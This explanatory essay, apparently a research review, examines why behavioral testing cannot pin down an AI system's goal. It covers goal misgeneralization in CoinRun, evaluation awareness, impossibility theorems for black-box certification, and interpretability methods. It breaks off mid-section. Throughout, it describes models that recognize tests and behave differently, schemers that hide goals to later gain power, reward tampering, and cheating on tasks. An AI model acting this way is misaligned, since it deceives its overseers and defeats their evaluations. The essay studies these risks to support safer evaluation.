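# Judging an AI system's goals when behavioral tests cannot separate them

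## When do behavioral tests stop telling two goals apart?

Developers infer an AI system's goal mostly by giving it tasks and asking which goal would explain its actions. Usually more than one goal would. A system that has behaved well in every test may have the goal its developers intended, or a different goal that has so far called for the same actions. The difference will show only if the system later meets a situation in which the two goals call for different actions.

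A system's goal here means whatever its actions reliably bring about across many situations, and a candidate goal is any goal that would explain the behavior seen so far. For example, suppose an assistant was trained on human ratings, which strengthened the kind of answers people rated highly. Its candidate goals include doing what users want and doing what gets approved. People mostly approve of getting what they want, so both goals lead to the same answers on ordinary requests, and a long record of good answers supports both.

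Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two candidate goals A and B:

odds of A against B after testing = odds before testing × (probability of the observed behavior under A ÷ its probability under B)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the Bayes factor. If both goals lead to the same actions in every test, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many more tests of the same kind are run.

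When behavioral tests cannot separate two goals, researchers need either another kind of evidence or a way to limit harm without knowing the goal. White-box methods use a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or activations (the values it computes from a particular input), not only its inputs and outputs. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If researchers understood it, they could estimate how likely each goal is before running any tests. Control measures, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious actions, limit the harm a system can do even if its goal is bad.

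Two more terms concern how much to trust test results. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training and in tests so that it can later gain power for some other goal. A schemer needs some evaluation awareness to scheme well, but a model with evaluation awareness isn't necessarily a schemer, since it can recognize a test and act no differently.

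### A test that works

A decorrelation test puts the system in a situation where two candidate goals that agreed in training call for different actions. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for the agent to succeed by memorizing a few routes.

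The result fits two goals equally well, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot without training the agent further. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still dodge enemies but used that skill to reach the wrong place.

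One such test is seldom enough to identify the goal. Even with the coin moved, "go right" and "go to the end wall" still predicted the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far, which ruled out the wall as its goal. Other possible goals no doubt remain, and each would need its own test level.

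Even CoinRun results need careful interpretation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a new agent in the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a blind program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent's 3.63-point advantage could come entirely from better dodging. Watching individual levels was more informative. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

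Researchers have also studied how much variety in training is needed to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing; in the third, 1% was enough. Training worked better with an adversary that looks for levels where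 the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, since a wrong goal tends to show in those levels.

It also matters whether an agent's choices in a new situation reflect stable preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given color and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict which of two the agent will choose. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favorite in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. So a decorrelation test on agents like these measures a stable preference. That preference may be left over from earlier training, though, because features of the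 first-stage target still attracted agents after the second stage, even where the second target lacked them.

### Four ways such tests run out

Behavioral tests could separate the two goals in CoinRun because four conditions held, each of which can fail in other cases. The researchers could build the level they needed, and the agent had no notion of being in an experiment. Anyone watching could see that fetching the coin was right and running past it was wrong. The two goals also led to different behavior in some situations.

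A feasible environment is a situation that testers can build, run and judge, and some goals lead to different behavior only outside such environments. In the approval example, the two goals would produce the most clearly different behavior if the assistant could seize the rating process and award itself approval from then on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats such reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, like that of the agent that ran past the coin. A developer can stage a toy version with a sham rating system, but no responsible developer can give a powerful model real and lasting control over its own oversight to see what happens, because the bad outcome would be the harm that the test was meant to prevent. The remedy of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same limit. It assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have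 found them, and the paper concedes that other assumptions may be necessary if every level within reach before deployment is non-distinguishing.

The problem is milder when testers could have staged a situation that separates the two goals but did not think of it. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests aimed at that behavior, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that no permitted solution exists. This is a sensible decorrelation test, but Anthropic added it only after the incidents showed what to test for.

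Another weakness of the sham rating system is that the model may recognize it as a sham. An approval-seeking assistant that thinks its honesty is being tested will be honest, because the testers will approve of honesty, and so it will act exactly as a user-serving assistant would. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if models behave differently in evaluations than in deployment, the results no longer support the safety decisions that companies base on them.

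Models often recognize that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits, an examination of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which direction awareness shifted those choices, or how far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

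Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is more disputed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that a model can recognize a test without acting on that recognition, and cites earlier work in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, although models that behave better when they recognize a test would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate considerably, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated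 objective was true or false.

A small experiment on a newer model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong post, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line at the top, saying roughly that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured, and the second part was what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's study. Such results can mislead in either direction about a model's goal, because they depend partly on what the model guesses the testers want, and a wrong guess can make the model look worse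 than it is.

Some testers now measure both how a model behaves and whether it can tell a test from real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well and how readily the models distinguished these scenarios from real deployment.

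Even if testers can build the situation and the model takes it as real, they still have to judge which action was better. To separate doing what users want from doing what gets approved, they need a case where people would approve of the wrong thing. Sometimes this is easy to arrange. A tester can hide an error in a long contract, ask for a summary, and see whether the assistant reports the error or writes a smooth summary that a hurried reader would rate more highly. This works because the tester knows where the error is. When no tester can check the work, as with a security review of a system too large for anyone to read, there is no known answer to compare it against. If two reviews both look thorough and the tester picks the more convincing one, the test has again measured only which one gets approved.

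In a later part of the study by Armstrong and colleagues, their company's program processed unlabeled CoinRun levels with the coin moved and produced two candidate rewards, in effect "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then pick the correct reward by looking at one typical picture of each. The agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels when retrained with that choice, compared with 65.42% when it pursued an average of the two rewards. No pair of pictures would let a person make the same choice in the security review. Automated judges offer no obvious solution either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites findings that they may fail to score answers reliably on tasks they cannot solve themselves.

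The hypothesis that a model's goal is approval has some empirical basis. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. This does not show that approval was the model's goal, since even a conscientious employee who cares about the work thinks about performance reviews.

Last, two goals may agree in every possible situation. Suppose "what gets approved" means what users would approve of if they knew everything relevant, and suppose this is always the same as what they want. Then no test could separate the two goals. The simplest mathematical case is a reward function and the same function multiplied by two, which rank all policies identically. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work on inferring rewards from behavior, separate this case from the one where some situation would tell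 the goals apart but the observer has not seen it. The distinction matters because the danger comes from goals that differ in situations the tester cannot reach. If two goals agree everywhere, the choice between them makes no difference to what the system currently does, so a tester can ignore it.

### What the theorems establish

Santos-Grueiro gives the problem a formal shape. A test regime E, meaning a benchmark or any other fixed procedure, can produce only a finite set of interaction histories. Each hypothesis θ about the system's goal implies a policy, which gives the probability of every action in view of the history so far and of any signal z that hints at whether this is a test. Running the policy under E yields a probability distribution over test results, P(θ). The indistinguishability set of the true hypothesis θ* is then the set of all hypotheses with the same distribution:

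I(E, θ*) = { θ : P(θ) = P(θ*) under E }

Put simply, it holds every candidate goal that would produce the same test results. The theorem needs three assumptions.

- The testers see behavior only on a finite set of histories.
- Some of the hypotheses allow the system to act on signals that hint at a test.
- At least two hypotheses agree on everything the testers can see and differ somewhere else.

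It follows that no behavioral test within that regime can identify the true hypothesis. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of each move by the testers and each reply by the system. The testers' probabilities are the same under both hypotheses because the procedure is the same, and the system's are the same by assumption. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and no amount of extra data from the same regime can distinguish them.

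The third assumption comes close to being the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says outright that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The theorem is useful because it shows that an argument for trusting the tests has to dispute one of the assumptions. Someone could argue that training never produces the second kind of policy, or that the tests cover everything that matters. Evaluation awareness makes the third assumption easier to believe, because it gives a policy a simple cue for switching its behavior, but the theorem doesn't require it, since two policies can agree on all tested histories without any such cue.

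A toy simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how much two policies that perform alike in tests can differ in deployment. An agent has to cross a grid with lava in it. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time after deployment. One policy always avoids the lava, and the other takes the safe route where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere. Over 100,000 episodes each, the first policy's failure rate rose from 0.009% in tests to 0.024% in deployment, while the second's rose from 0.008% to 48.381%. Both policies were written by hand, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often training produces such policies. The paper also presents a small language model that passes a fixed test perfectly but follows a different policy outside it, which shows that this can happen in models of the current type.

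The same framework yields one hopeful result. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities a system gives to any set of actions in tests and in deployment, and let I be the information, in nats, that its observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then V is at most √(2I). If the observations carry no such information, behavior cannot differ, which is the argument for making tests realistic. However, the bound is loose. When tests and deployment are equally likely, I can be at most about 0.69, yet an I of only 0.02 already allows a difference of 20 percentage points. Realism also can't help much when nobody can stage the deployment situation, because the system can then recognize deployment from the situation itself.

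Liu's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, examines what it would take to certify a claim about a system, which means supporting the claim strongly enough to rely on it in a stated deployment, under stated assumptions. The claim is that the chance of harm in deployment stays below some limit, so the result applies even if the tester has no interest in goals. Suppose deployment contains a set of bad histories that the tests never reach, and nothing rules out a policy that behaves differently there. Then a safe policy can have an unsafe counterpart that behaves the same way on every history the testers can reach and fails on the bad set. The two policies produce test transcripts with the same probabilities, so the testers cannot tell them apart from the transcripts, even if they make no statistical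 mistake.

If the tests do reach the bad set, but rarely, testing works in principle and the question becomes one of cost. Liu shows that when a test episode reaches the bad set with probability ε, reliable detection takes a number of episodes on the order of 1/ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, supplies a formula with the constant in it. One episode misses the failure with probability 1 − ε, so m independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which for small ε is very nearly e^(−εm). To push that below a tolerated chance of missing, η, the testers need

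m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

If a failure occurs on average once in a million episodes, testing would need about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (η = 0.05, ln(1/η) ≈ 3.0, m ≈ 3 million). A 99% chance would take about 4.6 million. With only one million episodes, there would be a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. At the same failure rate, in a service that handles 100 million episodes a day, the failure would occur about a hundred times daily.

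The three million figure is too low if testers don't recognize the failure when they see it. They may well miss it in an assistant that seeks approval, because people approve of its failures. But a tester who has a good idea of where to look, instead of drawing episodes blindly, can raise ε many times over, and then the figure is too high.

Liu grants that tests are still useful for debugging and for estimating risk in the kinds of situations they cover. But they can serve as a certificate only with a bridge assumption, which links the histories in the tests to the histories in deployment. Liu lists several sources for this assumption. Testers can cover a wider set of situations, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Developers can restrict the system's structure so that the troublesome policies are impossible, for instance by withholding the information such a policy would have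 to act on. Or they can use trusted non-behavioral evidence, such as a white-box reading of the model's activations or a well-founded account of what its training tends to produce. If researchers have checked a reading only against behavior in tests, they don't yet have grounds to trust it in situations that no test reached.

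## Is there a goal inside the network to be read?

A white-box reading could supply the non-behavioral evidence that Liu asks for, but only if researchers know what they are looking for. Suppose they look for a goal inside the assistant trained on human ratings. They might find a component that represents "get approved" and steers the assistant's answers. Or there might be no such component, and "it seeks approval" might just be a good summary of what the assistant does and would do.

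### Two accounts of what a goal is

On a dispositional account, a system's goal is a pattern in how it behaves and would behave. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and it has those beliefs and desires to the extent that the predictions succeed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts this view. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) similarly defines a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones it didn't encounter in training. Under this definition, a model may represent its objective internally but doesn't have to.

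On a representational account, a goal is a structure inside the system that drives its actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) deals with this kind of goal. It introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by an objective stored inside it. Training produces this objective, but it may differ from what the training rewarded.

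A chess example from Smith and colleagues shows how the accounts can disagree. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that a piece behind it can attack. An opponent who notices this habit can exploit it. But the program need not represent discovered attacks, because the search may find each one separately. The habit is real on a dispositional account, even if there is no representation of it to find inside the program.

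If goals are internal structures, a thorough search that finds no approval-seeking structure is evidence that the assistant doesn't seek approval. If goals are patterns of behavior, the same result is much weaker evidence, because the whole network may produce the pattern without any one part being responsible. Finding such a structure is useful on either account, provided the structure predicts what the system will do in untested situations.

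### Goals that behavior cannot fix

Several goals can fit a system's behavior even when we know that behavior completely. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually write a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The optimal policy collects the most total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

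Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how far someone can change the rewards without changing the optimal policy. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero wherever the task ends. Then add this to every reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later step. Because −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

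For example, a robot with γ = 0.9 stands in a hallway. It can leave by the front door for 5 points, or enter a storeroom for 0 points and then leave by the back door for 10. The potential is 2 in the hallway, 20 in the storeroom and 0 outside.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway to outside | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Hallway to storeroom | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
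| Storeroom to outside | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the front door is worth 5 and the storeroom route 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the new ones, they are worth 3 and 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both totals fall by 2, the hallway's potential, and the robot takes the storeroom route either way. But the two reward functions look like different goals. The original rewards the robot for leaving by the back door, while the new one rewards it for entering the storeroom and penalizes it for leaving. (It would still leave if it could wait there, because the added term would cost it 2 points for every step of waiting.)

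Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. Watching the robot learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the added rewards with one that doesn't but starts with correspondingly different estimates of what each action is worth. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad category of policies their behavior is indistinguishable.

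The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption because they wanted to know whether a machine could learn human preferences by watching people, who make mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, and every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains it equally well.

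Their first theorem is that any reward function at all can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. A more troubling case comes from changing signs. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A perfect maximizer of a reward function R and a perfect minimizer of −R behave identically. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin may have been skilled at reaching the end of the level, or it may have had the goal of avoiding the end and chosen the worst possible action for that goal every time.

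Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle the question if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Changing both signs takes very little extra code, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. Some useless explanations are also about as short as any can be. In one, the agent has no goal and its planner always produces π. In another, the agent is rewarded at each step for doing exactly what it does. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and these contain hardly any more. A sensible account of a person's preferences is probably longer, because it must also specify which of their actions are mistakes, and by how much. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the whole result assumes a programming language that wasn't designed to favor one answer.

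The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy, so further tests cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

This matters less for predicting an AI system than for learning what people want. Someone who knew a system's entire policy would know what it would do in every situation, including the dangerous ones, and would not need to know its goal. But testers know only part of the policy and hope to use the goal to predict the rest. To do so, they must assume the system will pursue its goal about as competently in new situations as in the ones they watched. This assumption seems reasonable for a platform game, where the agent kept dodging enemies after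 the coin had moved, but it is less obviously reasonable for a situation unlike anything in training.

### Do the weights settle it?

Researchers can learn more from a network's weights than from its policy, because the weights contain the procedure that produces the policy. In principle, they could find out whether the network responds to each situation using something like a lookup table or compares several options and picks the best. If it compares options, they can reject the explanation in which the planner ignores rewards, at least as a description of how the network works.

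The problem with signs remains in a milder form. Suppose researchers find that the network computes a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number. They would naturally call that number a value, or a cost if the network picked the lowest. Either way, they assume that the step that makes the choice works properly, and hardly anyone would object.

Labels are harder to assign when the parts of a network aren't so distinct. A signal that sends an agent to a certain place could be a desire to be there, or a belief that something it wants is there. The weights are only numbers, so researchers have to supply their own criterion for telling desires from beliefs, for instance that beliefs change with new information and desires mostly don't. Access to the weights therefore avoids the theorem as Armstrong and Mindermann stated it, but calling some mechanism "the goal" still requires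 a further assumption of the kind they describe. Access to the weights also lets researchers test some of what the label implies, by changing the mechanism and checking whether behavior changes as expected.

### What researchers have found in small agents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran tests of this kind on an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances, including that from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predicted the choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent has several goals and that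 its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

They then looked halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the contents of these channels with those from another maze. In 40% of 200 mazes, swapping in contents from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes split. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching spot in the maze.

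The edits gave only partial control of the agent. Some spots were much harder to send it to than others, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

This is good evidence for an internal structure that drives action, but it is less clear that the structure is a goal. The 11 channels carry the cheese's location, which sounds more like a belief. After an edit, the agent may have a new target, or it may have the same target and a false belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues speak of goal representations, but they also found that subtracting the activity caused by the cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Whether the agent goes to the cheese or to the corner must depend on how later layers use the location, which is still unexplained.

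Researchers know much more about agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what their moves would do. Even so, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of them had an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

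Bush, Chung and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such plans affect what the agent does. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict for each square whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers gave the agent more time to compute by making it stand still for five steps before moving.

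Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to make the agent plan the long one. For the agent's own path, this worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. For a box's path, it worked in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random edits of the same size worked about 30% of the time for the agent's path and 4.1% to 31.5% of the time for the box's. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed how the agent reached its goal without changing the goal.

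Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the procedure. Individual channels stand for directions, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. The network starts partial routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the 37 remaining channels reduced it by 10.5%. Understanding the procedure also allowed the researchers to extend it. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they strengthened the weights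 that extend routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents which pursue a goal by internal optimization, mesa-optimizers in Hubinger's sense, exist. The evidence for an internal search is strong, and the main components turned up in four other networks trained separately. They also compare the activations to an estimate of how good each move is, but the activations leave out part of the training reward, a penalty of 0.1 points per step that made short routes score higher. The agent still usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

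On a dispositional account, this agent prefers short routes, at least in ordinary levels, while on a representational account it doesn't value them at all and its search just happens to favor them. Researchers could predict from the mechanism when the preference would fail, which is what testers want from a white-box method. But the network was small, and its main goal was never in doubt. Even there, nobody found a separate component that represented "put boxes on targets" and could be exchanged for another goal. The aim seems to be built into how the search begins at the boxes and targets and how it ends. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether current language-model agents optimize an internal goal in this way.

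### The missing account of beliefs and intentions

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a further difficulty that language models raise for deception detectors, such as a probe that warns when a model is trying to mislead someone. To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. But a false statement is deceptive only if the model believes something else and intends to give someone a false belief. Researchers therefore need to know the model's beliefs and intentions before they can test a tool meant to reveal them.

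With animals, observers can usually guess the motive. A hungry dog wants food, so its actions show where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and the same action fits many combinations of the two. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who conceals a possible security breach from the president. It assured him that all was well, but its answer also described the guard's posture and expression, as a novel would. The benchmark would score this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained this so persistently that they think the instruction changed what it believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

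Researchers who look for lies instead of deception still have to know what the model believes, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Training a chosen belief into a model doesn't solve this, since they then have to check whether the model acquired it. Even with reliable labels, the search could fail, because different cases of deception might have no internal mechanism in common, as with the chess program's discovered attacks.

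The best reply is that researchers can often do without a general theory of belief and intention. Bush and colleagues didn't need one to read plans in a Sokoban network. If a probe predicted that a box would go left, they could check by watching where it went. A similar check may work for language models that act as agents, since a coding agent's actions may contradict its reports. Researchers can also vary what a model has reason to believe and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. Smith and colleagues recommend work of this kind, and they expect strategic deception to be identifiable in principle, as it is in some animals.

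This reply is convincing for plans and for many beliefs, because later behavior provides the labels. It is less convincing for a goal that would affect behavior only in situations that testers can't create. If a probe indicates that an assistant would seize control of its own ratings, researchers can't safely wait to see whether it does. They have to validate the probe on goals whose effects they can observe, and then assume that it works equally well on this one.

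### When two goals agree everywhere

The hallway robot's two reward functions lead to the same actions in every situation, as long as the robot plans perfectly and keeps the same discount factor. On a dispositional account, it may make no sense to ask which goal the robot has. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary beliefs. Someone who has left a keycard at home may not believe specifically that it is on the bed, or in a coat pocket, and there may be no exact fact about what they believe. On a representational account, the question of which goal the robot has does have an answer, because the robot may compute with one reward function's numbers and not the other's.

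The answer can matter if someone modifies the robot. Suppose its developers save computing power by letting it consider only the next reward. With the original rewards, it leaves by the front door because 5 is more than 0, and with the new ones, it enters the storeroom because 16 is more than 3. If someone "repaired" the planner of a perfect minimizer of −R so that it maximized, its behavior would change even more, because it would then do the opposite of what it did before. Retraining a system or giving it more time to think could also separate goals that used to produce the same behavior.

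Behavioral tests may fail to separate two goals only because the system is closely controlled. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) describes a model that hides goals its designers didn't intend, but acts as they intend 100% of the time because they would certainly catch any misbehavior. Apollo Research says that such a model may be safe in practice, though the arrangement could be fragile. The model's goals and the intended ones still call for different actions in some possible situations, such as when the controls have failed and the model knows it.

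## How is a network's internal activity turned into a claim about its goal?

In the maze network, the grid of activations matched the grid of the maze, so Mini and colleagues could see which channels tracked the cheese. Language models have no such visual correspondence. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. To learn from these vectors, the model's activations, whether an assistant seeks approval, researchers have to find out which concepts they represent and then argue from those concepts to a goal.

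### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A linear probe tests for one concept that researchers choose in advance. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

To find the weights, researchers collect activations from examples with and without the concept. The simplest method uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors as w. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) compared ten probes for evaluation awareness. Some of the probes were built from pairs of prompts that set up either a test or real use, and others from samples of a model's reasoning that did or didn't mention being tested.

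Probes take little compute, and because a probe is only a weighted sum of the network's activations, it can add little that the network hasn't already computed. But training a probe requires labeled examples, and researchers can't confidently label examples of the assistant seeking approval, for the same reason that Smith and colleagues give for deception. They can easily label texts that mention approval, but a probe trained on those may detect only the topic.

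A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, a long list of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then have to interpret each feature, usually by reading the passages where it is most active. They can check an interpretation by artificially increasing the feature's activation. When Anthropic did this with a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started talking about the bridge.

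An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million training examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the place in a text where the activations were taken. Researchers hope that an oracle trained this way will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

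To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle was not trained on activations from such models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It was still wrong most of the time, and its training didn't teach it to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answer would add nothing to what a person could learn by reading the transcript. Text reconstruction can't explain the secret-word result, because the word wasn't in the transcript.

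### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask an oracle whether the assistant wants approval, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a method that needs neither questions nor labels, and tested it mainly on Claude models.

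A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two further copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes an explanation z, a few short paragraphs of text. The activation reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

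L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and reconstructing from the text gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

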